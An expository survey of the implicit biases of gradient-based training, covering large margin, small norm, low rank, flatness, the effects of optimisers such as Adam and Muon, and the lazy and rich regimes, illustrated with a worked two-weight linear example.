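# The implicit biases of stochastic gradient descent: how they relate and whether they can be unified

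## What is an implicit bias, and how many has SGD been said to have?

In machine learning, an implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others without an added penalty that favours them. Many authors call this implicit regularisation. The subject developed around neural networks, which are functions whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training a network means changing its weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on a set of training examples. A network generalises if it also does well on other examples.

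Many networks are overparameterised: they have more weights than the training data can pin down. Endlessly many settings of the weights then fit every training example with a loss of zero. Each such setting is an interpolating solution, and since the loss is the same at all of them, the loss alone cannot explain why training ends at one and not another. (Not every modern network is in this position. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, notes that large language models often have fewer weights than training data.)

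### The puzzle of memorised labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made this urgent with a simple experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy both times. On unseen photographs it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, about chance, after training on the random ones. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels without retuning.

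So the network can memorise noise. What it is able to represent was the same in both runs, so that alone cannot explain its success. Explicit regularisers, which engineers add to discourage overfitting, do not explain it either. Random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain but a small one compared with how far above chance the network already was without them.

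Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) had already met the same problem in a different way in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*. On the MNIST handwritten digits, a network with 32 hidden units could reach zero training error. Adding more units should then have raised the test error, but it kept falling. They concluded that most of a large network's solutions with zero training error "would horribly overfit" and that the optimiser must be favouring one of low complexity, though they could not say which kind of complexity.

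The first half of that conclusion was an inference, since Neyshabur and his co-authors had not sampled the solutions to see how many were bad. The volume hypothesis, which Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) examine in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, instead holds that solutions that generalise well fill most of the low-loss region, so almost any search would find them. The evidence is mixed. In their experiments on networks with binary weights, the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. As for the second half of the conclusion, the evidence from Neyshabur and his co-authors was not specific to stochastic gradient descent, because they got almost the same results with conjugate gradients on the full training set, a method without random sampling.

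### The vocabulary of training

Gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss over the whole training set and moves the weights a short way against it, from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate, or step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead computes the gradient on a small random sample of the examples, called a mini-batch, so each step is a noisy version of the full step. The batch size is the number of examples in a mini-batch. Gradient flow is the continuous path that gradient descent follows as η shrinks to zero. Theorists like it because it is easier to analyse, and much of what people loosely call "the implicit bias of SGD" consists of theorems about gradient flow.

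The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and it describes how the loss curves around a point. Its largest eigenvalue is the sharpness. Solutions with low sharpness are called flat.

### One data point, many solutions

A simple example is a linear model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained on a single data point, x = (1, 2), with target 5. Every choice of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits the data perfectly.

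If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is the error times x, so every step of gradient descent moves w along the direction (1, 2), whatever the learning rate. If training starts at zero, w is always a multiple of (1, 2), and the only multiple on the line is (1, 2) itself. With η = 0.1, w moves from zero to (0.5, 1) and then to (0.75, 1.5), halving the remaining error at each step. The end point is the interpolating solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, because the direction (1, 2) is perpendicular to the line, as is the shortest path from the origin to it.

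Zhang and colleagues give the general version. When SGD on a linear model starts from zero, it stays in the span of the data points. The only interpolating solution in that span is the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. A different starting point can lead to a different solution. In the example, gradient descent from (1, 0) ends at (1.8, 1.6), the solution nearest to its starting point.

Changing the algorithm changes it as well. Coordinate descent updates one weight at a time, and its greedy version always picks the weight with the largest gradient. In the example this is always w₂, so the algorithm ends at (0, 2.5), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values (the ℓ1 norm; the Euclidean norm is the ℓ2 norm). Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023) use this contrast in their lecture notes, *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, to show that an algorithm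 can create a preference by itself. Coordinate descent approximately minimises the ℓ1 norm and tends to give sparse solutions, with many coefficients at zero, while gradient descent does not.

| Solution | How to reach it | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm | Prediction at the new input (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | gradient descent from zero | 2.24 | 3 | 4 |
| (0, 2.5) | greedy coordinate descent from zero | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
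| (1.8, 1.6) | gradient descent from (1, 0) | 2.41 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| (5, 0) | gradient descent from (4, −2) | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The last column shows why implicit bias matters. All four solutions have zero training loss, but their predictions for an unseen input differ by a factor of four.

In this linear form of the example, all points on the line are equally flat. The Hessian is the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) at every w, so the sharpness is always 5. Zhang and colleagues make the same point for linear models in general. Mini-batch noise can't play a part either, since SGD and gradient descent are the same with one data point.

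They also warn that a smaller norm does not always mean a lower test error. Their minimum-norm fit to MNIST had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. When they first passed the images through a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%. A small norm identifies the solution that SGD reaches within one model, but it did not predict which of these two models would have the lower test error.

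### Implicit, explicit and inductive

Explicit regularisation changes the objective. Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the example with λ = 5 moves the best w to (0.5, 1), which predicts 2.5 and no longer fits the data. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 reaches the same point after one step, with no penalty in its objective. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of match to measure implicit regularisation. The method computes the gradient of the loss at the point where training stopped and looks for the penalty whose gradient would cancel it. In the example the loss gradient is (−2.5, −5), and a quadratic penalty with λ = 5 cancels it.

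The line between explicit and implicit regularisation is partly a convention. Zhang and colleagues count dropout, which switches off random units during training, as explicit, while Rudoler and colleagues count it as implicit and use their method to estimate its effect.

Inductive bias is the wider term, covering any preference of the whole learning system for some functions over others, including preferences that come from the architecture. Gerbelot and colleagues explain that every learner needs one because, by the "no free lunch" theorem, for any learning rule there is some distribution of data on which it does little better than guess. In the example, choosing a linear function with no constant term is already an inductive bias, because it forces the prediction 10 at the input (2, 4) whichever solution training finds.

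Wilson distinguishes restriction biases, which rule functions out, from soft biases, which only rank them. For example, a 15th-order polynomial whose penalty grows with the order of each term can represent wild curves, yet it fits a straight line when the data lie on one. Wilson argues that neural networks have soft biases that strengthen as the networks grow, and that the implicit bias of stochastic optimisers is not necessary for generalisation. Part of the evidence is that full-batch gradient descent trains large residual networks nearly as well as SGD. This removes mini-batch noise from the explanation, but gradient descent has its own implicit bias. The stronger evidence comes from "guess and check", which draws random weights until some fit the data and so uses no gradient. Its results depend on the network, though. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander,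 Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves for simple settings that guess and check generalises worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper.

### Six claimed biases

Researchers have attributed at least six preferences to training, though the count depends on how one groups them. One is for a large margin. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent on separable data turns towards the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training point once the weights are normalised. The example above shows a second bias, which concerns the norm. A third, towards low rank, appears when the model is a product of matrices. Gerbelot and colleagues describe experiments in which gradient descent fills in the missing entries of a rank-2 matrix far better when the unknown matrix is written as a product UVᵀ than when it is trained directly, although the product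 can represent every matrix.

Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate η can settle only where the sharpness is below 2/η. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (Fojtik, Matveev and colleagues, 2025) accordingly attributes the norm bias to gradient flow and the flatness bias to the step size. Whether flatness improves generalisation is disputed. The review of earlier work in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) cites both correlations between the two and later findings that they need not vary together.

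The fifth claim is that networks learn simple functions first and complicated ones later. Papers usually call this "simplicity bias", as in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), which compares SGD with the optimiser Adam, but the term can also mean that the finished network relies on simple features, which is a separate claim. The sixth claim, large volume, is the only one that does not attribute the effect to SGD.

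| Claimed bias | Quantity preferred | Property of | Ingredient usually credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, weights normalised | the function in linear models; the weights in nonlinear networks | small steps, with a logistic-type loss |
| Small norm | ℓ2 or ℓ1 size | the weights, which the architecture translates into a property of the function | small steps, initialisation, architecture |
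| Low rank | number of independent directions in a matrix | the function if the matrix is the model; otherwise the weights | small initialisation, architecture |
| Flatness | low sharpness, or a low trace of the Hessian | the weights | large steps, noise |
| Simple functions first | early learning of simple parts of the task | the path | small initialisation, architecture |
| Large volume | share of the low-loss region that a kind of solution fills | the weights, as a region | architecture |

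The third column is harder to interpret than it looks, because two settings of the weights can compute the same function and still differ in norm and sharpness. A preference among weights therefore affects predictions in a known way only once the architecture is known. For this reason, Gerbelot and colleagues rank the architecture as the first ingredient, since it determines how a change in the weights changes the function. They put the geometry of the search second (gradient descent against coordinate descent, say), and settings such as initialisation, batch size and step size last. They work mostly with small steps, and their ranking is in tension with the flatness row.

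### The open question, and three meanings of "unified"

It is an open question whether these rows describe one thing. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues list this question third among ten open directions for the field: "Does deep learning implicitly minimize some notion of functional complexity?" They observe that the idea has "surfaced many times under different names", including implicit regularisation, maximum margin bias, simplicity bias and spectral bias (the tendency to learn slowly varying functions first), and that researchers have made it precise only in highly specific settings. They also ask whether such a notion, if it exists, is Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that computes the function), circuit size, weight norm or something else, and where the minimisation is exact. Their list of names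 does not include flatness, but a separate entry, Open Direction 8, covers how the curvature of the loss relates to architecture, features and generalisation.

"Unified" can mean three different things here.

One bias may imply another. For linear classifiers, maximizing the margin is equivalent to minimizing the norm of the weights w, subject to every training point being classified with w·x at least 1 on the correct side. If the only training point is (1, 2), with label +1, the direction with the largest margin is that of (1, 2), and the shortest w with w·x ≥ 1 is (0.2, 0.4), which points the same way. Such implications are theorems, so they are guaranteed only for the models the theorems cover.

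One mechanism may produce several biases, and these need not agree. Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) work out an example in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*. They write each coefficient w of a linear model as a product uv. Doubling u and halving v leaves w unchanged, which is a parameter symmetry, and gradient flow keeps the imbalance u² − v² constant. An SGD step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²g², where g is the mini-batch gradient with respect to w, so with moderate steps the imbalance decays towards zero. Among balanced weights, the volume available to a coefficient is proportional to 1/|w|, which favours coefficients near zero. When they replace the product with another formula that has its own symmetry, the same mechanism favours coefficients at −1 and +1. The argument assumes that w settles much faster than the imbalance.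 The decay also stops wherever every mini-batch gradient is zero, as happens at an interpolating solution unless something keeps adding noise.

Finally, one complexity measure may cover all the biases, so that training always reaches the interpolating solution with the lowest value of that measure. Open Direction 3 is to find such a measure, and the example already limits what it can be. The same model trained on the same data ends at (1, 2) or (1.8, 1.6) depending on where gradient descent starts, and at (0, 2.5) if coordinate descent is used instead. No fixed ranking of the points on the line puts all three first, so an exact measure would have to include the algorithm and the starting weights in its definition, or apply only after both are fixed.

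## Which solution does gradient descent pick when its steps are very small?

For linear models, the exact answer is known and depends on the loss. In the example with x = (1, 2) and target 5, the squared loss reaches zero at finite weights, so training converges to a point on the line of solutions. The usual classification losses approach zero but never reach it, so the weights keep growing throughout training and only their direction converges.

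### Regression: the shortest solution

Weights that start at zero stay in the span of the data, because every update is a combination of data points. The interpolating solution w in that span is the shortest one. Any other interpolating solution w′ gives the same predictions on the training inputs, so the difference v = w′ − w is perpendicular to every data point, and hence to w. By Pythagoras, ‖w′‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², so w′ is longer than w. In the example, the solutions are (1, 2) + s(2, −1), with squared length 5 + 5s², so the shortest is (1, 2).

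Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) show in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that this argument works for any loss with a single minimum at the right answer. It also works with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, provided training starts at zero. The step size does not change the solution as long as training converges, so in linear regression the steps need not be very small.

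### Classification: the largest margin

For a point x with label y = ±1, the exponential loss is e^(−q) and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−q)), where q = y w·x. If some w classifies every training point correctly, the data are separable, and scaling that w up always lowers the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where the weights go. For any starting point and any step size below a stability limit,

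w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector with yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every training point. The remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t, and for almost every dataset it stays bounded. The norm of w therefore goes to infinity, while its direction converges to that of ŵ, the maximum-margin classifier.

Suppose the point (1, 2) in the earlier example has the label +1 and the loss is exponential. Gradient flow from zero then follows w(t) = (0.2, 0.4) log(1 + 5t) exactly, where (0.2, 0.4) is the maximum-margin solution from that example.

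Gradient descent maximizes the margin because the loss has an exponential tail. If we add a second training point, (3, 3), also with label +1, ŵ is still (0.2, 0.4), which gives an output of 1 on the first point and 1.8 on the second. Each point's contribution to the gradient is scaled by e^(−w·x), so once w is close to ŵ log t, the two scaling factors are about t^(−1) and t^(−1.8). At t = 10⁶, the first factor is roughly 63,000 times the second. Late updates come almost entirely from the points nearest the boundary, the support vectors. Since the weights grow without limit, these late updates outweigh everything that came before, including the starting weights.

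In regression, starting at (1, 0) permanently affects the solution, which ends at (1.8, 1.6). In classification, the effect of the start on the direction fades, but very slowly. If gradient flow on the single point (1, 2) starts at (1, 0), its direction is initially 63 degrees away from the maximum-margin direction. At t = 10⁶ the loss is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, but the angle is still 7.4 degrees. At t = 10¹² it is 3.9 degrees. In general, the loss falls like 1/t, while the error in the direction falls only like 1/log t for almost every dataset. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why it can help to keep training long after the training error has reached zero.

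Adding a constant term b changes the solution slightly. If b is the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, gradient descent minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas the standard maximum-margin problem minimises only ‖w‖².

### Why small norm and large margin are the same problem

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) shows that the equivalence of small norm and large margin holds for homogeneous models, which include linear classifiers and many neural networks. A model is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L. A linear model has L = 1. A network with ReLU units, which keep positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero, has L equal to its number of layers if it has no bias terms (added constants) or connections that skip layers.

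For a given direction of the weights, let γ be the smallest value of yᵢ f(xᵢ) over the training points when the weights have norm 1. At norm r this smallest value is r^L γ, so the weights need a norm of at least γ^(−1/L) for it to reach 1. This required norm shrinks as γ grows, so the direction with the largest γ needs the smallest norm. In the example, the direction of (1, 2) has γ = 2.24 and needs norm 0.447, while the direction (0, 1) has γ = 2 and needs norm 0.5.

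So for homogeneous classifiers with a logistic-type loss, the large-margin bias and the small-norm bias are the same bias. However, γ is a distance to the decision boundary only in a linear model. In a nonlinear network, γ is a normalised output, and the distance to the boundary also depends on how fast the output changes with the input.

### Homogeneous networks and KKT points

Lyu and Li then ask whether training solves this problem in a deep homogeneous network. They assume that the training loss at some point gets low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training point correctly, and prove that from then on a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases under gradient flow. For the exponential loss, this smoothed margin is log(1/loss)/‖θ‖^L, where θ is all the weights. They prove a similar result for gradient descent with small steps on smooth networks.

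In their experiment on MNIST digits, a convolutional network trained at a constant learning rate had a normalised margin of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 epochs (passes through the data). When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³.

Their theorem left open whether the direction of the weights converges, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for networks built from the usual components. They also showed that every weight matrix in a deep, fully connected linear network approaches rank one, so in that model the margin bias also leads to a low-rank bias.

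What the weights converge to is the direction of a KKT point, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. The problem is to minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training point. A θ that meets these constraints is a KKT point if there are numbers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ),

with λᵢ = 0 for every point whose output yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) exceeds 1. In words, the weights are a non-negative combination of the gradients at the points that only just meet the constraint. For a linear model this condition is enough to identify the maximum margin. For a deeper network it is necessary but not sufficient, much as a zero gradient does not guarantee a minimum.

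Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) found in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that the gap matters even in tiny networks. One of their counterexamples uses the point (1, 2) with label +1 and a diagonal linear network, a linear model whose coefficients are products of weights, with output u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂. If training starts at u = v = (1, 0), u₂ and v₂ never move, because both are zero and the gradient for each is proportional to the other. Training converges in direction to u = v = (1, 0), which gives an output of 1 and has squared norm 2. But u = v = (0, 0.71) also gives an output of 1 and has squared norm 1. The solution that training finds is not even a local optimum, because u = v = (√(1 − ε), √(ε/2)) keeps the output at 1 with squared norm 2 − ε.

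In the limit, this result depends on starting the second coordinate at exactly zero, because any positive start eventually leads to the better solution. But that can take a very long time. If u₂ and v₂ start at 0.1, gradient flow on the exponential loss keeps u₂ = 0.1u₁². The second coordinate catches up with the first only when u₁ and u₂ both reach 10, and by then the loss is about 10⁻¹³⁰, far lower than any ordinary training run reaches.

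The failure for ReLU networks does not need a special initialisation. Vardi and colleagues take two hidden neurons and two training points, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label +1. If the first neuron starts out active on both points and the second on neither, the second never receives a gradient. The first then has to fit both points alone, which gives a squared norm of 8. If each neuron fitted one point, the squared norm would be about 3.9. Standard random initialisation produces such a start with a constant probability. As the two points come closer to lying in opposite directions, the ratio between the two norms grows without bound.

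Their results for other architectures are mixed:

| Network | What gradient flow reaches, once it classifies all the data correctly |
|---|---|
| Fully connected linear, any depth | the maximum margin |
| Two-layer linear without shared weights, no hidden neuron ending with zero weights | the maximum margin |
| Two-layer ReLU without shared weights, every neuron ending with a non-zero input on every training point | a local optimum, perhaps not the global one |
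| Two-layer fully connected ReLU in general | possibly not even a local optimum |
| Two-layer convolutional, linear or ReLU | possibly not even a local optimum |
| Diagonal linear with three or more layers | possibly not even a local optimum |

Gradient descent provably maximises the margin for some linear networks. For most other networks, existing proofs show only that the margin grows and that the direction of the weights converges to a point satisfying the first-order conditions for maximising the margin.

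### Networks that are not homogeneous

Many modern networks have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. The network's output then mixes terms of different orders in the weights, so it isn't homogeneous of any single degree L. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to nearly homogeneous networks, whose departure from homogeneity grows more slowly than the output as the weights grow. Once the loss is low enough for the highest-order term to dominate, the normalised margin rises almost steadily, and the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point of the margin problem for a simplified network that keeps only that term.

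The conditions cover activation functions such as GELU and Swish, and ResNets without batch normalisation. The KKT part also requires continuous derivatives, which plain ReLU lacks. The theory excludes normalisation layers and softmax attention because their outputs are bounded, so it does not cover the standard transformer.

### Regression with a ReLU

The squared loss is harder to analyze once the model is nonlinear, even with one neuron. A ReLU neuron with initial weights (−1, −1) has input −3 on the point (1, 2), so its output and gradient are both zero and it never learns the target 5. With more data, points can start or stop contributing to the gradient during training, which breaks the span argument. Earlier work showed that gradient flow finds the minimum-norm solution if the data points are exactly perpendicular to one another. It also showed that in the worst case no function of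 the weights describes which solution gradient flow finds, although that solution's norm is at most twice the minimum when training starts at zero.

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, study a case between these extremes, in which models with one or two ReLU neurons are trained on random data whose dimension is much larger than the number of examples n. With high probability, the set of examples that each neuron responds to settles quickly, and gradient descent ends close to the minimum-norm solution, at a distance of order √(n/‖λ‖₁), where ‖λ‖₁ is the total variance of the inputs. If all d input dimensions have variance 1, this is √(n/d), so 100 examples in a million dimensions give a distance of order 0.01. They also prove a lower bound of the same order, so the minimum-norm solution is a good approximation here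 but not exactly the one gradient descent picks.

### Other optimisers, other norms

Gradient descent belongs to a family of methods called steepest descent. Each method measures the size of a step with a particular norm, and its update is the v that minimises ∇L·v + ½‖v‖². The ℓ2 norm gives gradient descent, and the ℓ1 norm gives coordinate descent. The ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value among the entries of v, gives sign gradient descent. This method moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of that weight's gradient.

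For linear classifiers with logistic-type losses, Gunasekar and colleagues prove that steepest descent with suitably small steps converges in direction to the maximum margin measured in its own norm. On the point (1, 2) with label +1, three optimisers reach three classifiers:

| Optimiser | Norm | Shortest w with w·x ≥ 1 | Class of (−3, 2) | Class of (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | (0.2, 0.4) | + | + |
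| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | (0, 0.5) | + | − |
| Sign gradient descent | ℓ∞ | (0.33, 0.33) | − | + |

This rule does not carry over to the squared loss. Gunasekar and colleagues give an example with three weights and the ℓ4/3 norm in which steepest descent from zero does not reach the minimum-norm solution, even as the step size shrinks to zero. By contrast, mirror descent, which runs gradient descent in a geometry set by a convex function called the potential, ends at the interpolating solution with the lowest potential if it starts where the potential is lowest, whatever the step size. Some architectures make plain gradient descent behave like mirror descent. AdaGrad, which adapts each weight's step size to that weight's past gradients, has no such rule even with logistic-type losses, because its limit depends on the starting conditions.

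*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis et al., 2024) extended the classification result to deep homogeneous networks, showing that steepest descent in any norm reaches KKT points of that norm's margin problem. The first version of the theorem excluded coordinate descent and sign gradient descent, but a later proof covers both.

### Adam and Muon

Adam and Muon are among the most widely used optimisers for large networks, and neither is exactly steepest descent. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so every weight moves by a similar amount whatever the size of its gradient. Muon sets all the non-zero singular values of each weight matrix's update to 1. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors along each of its principal directions, and the largest is the matrix's spectral norm.

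In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) prove that Adam and Muon both come to approximate steepest descent when the learning rate decays. Each converges in direction to a KKT point of a margin problem, which uses the ℓ∞ norm for Adam and the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices for Muon. The proofs assume that the network is smooth and that the direction of the weights converges with a positive margin.

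They tested the prediction by training two-layer networks to sort 2,048 MNIST digits into even and odd, with ten random seeds, until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest ℓ2 margin, Adam and Signum (sign gradient descent with momentum) reached the largest ℓ∞ margins, and Muon reached the largest margin in its own norm. The pattern also held with ordinary ReLU units. The theorem covers these only if the gradients settle down, which they apparently did not do in these runs.

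Adam's result depends on whether the analysis includes the small constant that Adam adds to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. As the loss approaches zero, the gradients become much smaller than this constant, and Adam behaves much like gradient descent. This is why an earlier theorem that kept the constant gives the ℓ2 margin. Gronich and Vardi leave the constant out, arguing that it is negligible over a realistic run. This probably describes practice better, but the algorithm people use has a different limit.

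### Which optimiser generalises better?

None of these theorems shows which optimiser does better on unseen data. *The Rich and the Simple* reports cases where Adam does better. Its synthetic task has one cluster of negative points on the left and two clusters of positive points on the right, one high and one low, so the best boundary is bent. The paper proves that in a two-layer ReLU network, gradient flow turns every neuron towards the horizontal axis and learns a straight boundary. Sign gradient descent, which stands in for Adam, also uses the vertical direction and learns a bent boundary, with lower test error over a range of settings. The proof uses a linear loss and infinite data, so the difference comes from how the two algorithms weigh large and small gradients, not from the loss's exponential tail. Adam also did better than SGD on six benchmarks with spurious features, which predict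 the label in training but not elsewhere.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show that the ranking of SGD and Muon can reverse. They added a single pixel to each MNIST digit, whose position revealed the label, then tested on digits without it. SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the pixel was faint and a lower one when it was bright. They attribute this to SGD learning the strongest feature first, while Muon learns all features at about the same rate.

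A second experiment used a network in which seven input sources and seven output sources shared one hidden layer, and trained it on only 14 of the 49 possible input-output pairings. With SGD, the network learned a hidden layer of approximate rank 4, the true dimension of the task, and gave the right outputs on unseen pairings. With spectral gradient descent, a simplified Muon without momentum, it fitted the training pairings just as well, but it learned a higher-rank layer and gave wrong outputs on most of the unseen pairings.

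The theorems also may not identify a single solution, because several solutions can share the smallest norm. If the only training point were (1, 0) with label +1, every w = (1, w₂) with w₂ between −1 and 1 would have the smallest ℓ∞ norm that achieves a margin of 1. The spectral norm has the same problem. Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026), in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, therefore work out which maximum-margin solution spectral gradient descent selects. In their model, each input is a matrix containing a signal shared by its class and a "shortcut" unique to that example, which helps only with memorising wrong labels.

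In one simulation, Braun and colleagues used 100 examples and flipped each label with probability 0.45. When all the shortcuts shared a direction, spectral gradient descent classified new examples almost perfectly and gradient descent did little better than chance. When the shortcuts pointed in many directions, gradient descent was clearly better. Braun and colleagues also prove that a single step of spectral gradient descent can fit every corrupted label and still generalise well, but that further training moves the weights towards a maximum-margin direction that can do much worse on new data.

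## How do the architecture and the starting weights change the choice?

The optimisers in the previous section reached different solutions because they measure step size differently. Plain gradient descent can also reach different solutions on the same data if the same linear function is built from different weights. In the example with x = (1, 2) and target 5, gradient descent on w₁ and w₂ from zero ends at (1, 2). If each coefficient is written as w = u² − v² and gradient descent adjusts u and v instead, it can end almost anywhere between (1, 2) and (0, 2.5), depending on the size of the starting weights.

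### Lazy and rich training

A network is in the lazy regime when its weights move so little that it behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) then acts as a fixed list of features of the input x, and training is linear regression on those features. This makes the network a kernel method whose kernel, the neural tangent kernel, is the inner product of two inputs' feature lists. By the same argument as for linear regression, training ends at the interpolating solution that needs the smallest change in the weights. In the rich regime, the weights move far enough to change the features.

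Researchers first found the lazy regime in very wide networks, but *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) traced it to the scale of the model's output. Multiplying the output by a large enough factor makes essentially any model train lazily, provided its output starts near zero. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment from that paper, in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a network with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the hidden units grow and cluster around the three target directions. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly move, although the loss still falls.

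For homogeneous models, scaling up the output has the same effect as scaling up the starting weights, so theorists usually study the initialisation scale α. Width matters because it changes the scale at which a network becomes lazy. The usual starting weights, of order 1/√width, lead to lazy training as the width goes to infinity. Simon and colleagues explain that shrinking the last layer to order 1/width restores feature learning, because the weights must then change more to fit the data.

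### The diagonal network, solved

In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) worked out the whole transition for the diagonal linear network w = u² − v². They start every entry of u and v at α, so w starts at zero whatever α is. Using two squares lets w take either sign and start at zero without setting all the weights in u and v to zero, which would leave training stuck.

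For the single training point, let e = 5 − w·x be the remaining error and e²/2 the loss. The chain rule gives the gradient flow

du_i/dt = 2e x_i u_i and dv_i/dt = −2e x_i v_i.

Each weight grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, so the solution is exponential. Writing c for four times the integral of e over time,

u_i = α exp(c x_i/2), v_i = α exp(−c x_i/2), and therefore w_i = 2α² sinh(c x_i).

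The data enter only through the number c, which rises until w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. At α = 1, c stops at 0.447, which gives w = (0.92, 2.04). At α = 0.1, it stops at 2.745, which gives w = (0.16, 2.42).

| α | End point | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm | Prediction at (2, 1) | Growth of u₂ during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 2.24 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 1.005 times |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 2.24 | 2.96 | 3.89 | 1.56 times |
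| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 2.43 | 2.58 | 2.73 | 15.6 times |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 2.49 | 2.51 | 2.52 | 158 times |

At α = 10 the weights change by about half a percent, and the network finds the same solution as ordinary linear regression. At α = 0.01 some weights grow more than a hundredfold, and the network comes close to the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm.

The reason is clearest in the speed of w itself. The product u_i v_i stays equal to α² throughout, and from this it follows that

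dw_i/dt = 4√(w_i² + 4α⁴) · e x_i.

Ordinary gradient flow on w would have only the factor e x_i. When α is large, the square root is almost the same for both coefficients, so they move in the same proportions as in ordinary linear regression. When α is small, a coefficient speeds up as it grows. With α = 0.1, w₂ starts out moving twice as fast as w₁ because x₂ is twice x₁. By the time w₂ reaches 1, w₁ is only 0.1, and w₂ is moving about twenty times as fast.

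### Which function training minimises

Solving the formula for c x_i gives arcsinh(w_i/2α²) = c x_i. The left side is the slope, in the direction of w_i, of the function

Q(w) = α² Σᵢ q(w_i/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

So gradient flow on u and v changes ∇Q(w) at a rate of −4∇L(w), where L is the loss as a function of w. This is mirror flow, the continuous-time form of mirror descent, with potential Q. The factor 4 only changes the speed.

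Training ends at the lowest point of Q on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. At that lowest point, the gradient ∇Q(w) must be perpendicular to the line, so it is a multiple of x. The end point of training meets this condition, with c as the multiplier, and because Q is strictly convex, no other point on the line does. With more training points, ∇Q(w) is a combination of the data points and the same argument applies. Woodworth and colleagues prove the general result, assuming that gradient flow reaches zero loss.

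Near zero, q(z) is close to z²/4, so for large α the potential Q is roughly proportional to the squared ℓ2 norm. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log|z|, so Q divided by log(1/α²) approaches the ℓ1 norm as α shrinks. In the example, when α = 1, Q is 1.18 at (1, 2) and 1.42 at (0, 2.5). When α = 0.1, Q is 12.24 at (1, 2) and 11.32 at (0, 2.5), so the second point now has the lower potential.

In linear regression, training ends at the solution nearest to the starting weights, but here it can end elsewhere. For α = 0.1, the nearest setting of u and v that fits the data gives w = (0.03, 2.48), while gradient flow ends at (0.16, 2.42). Woodworth and colleagues show that the two solutions agree in the limits of very large and very small α but differ in between. As α shrinks, the nearest solution approaches the smallest ℓ1 norm much sooner than the gradient flow solution does.

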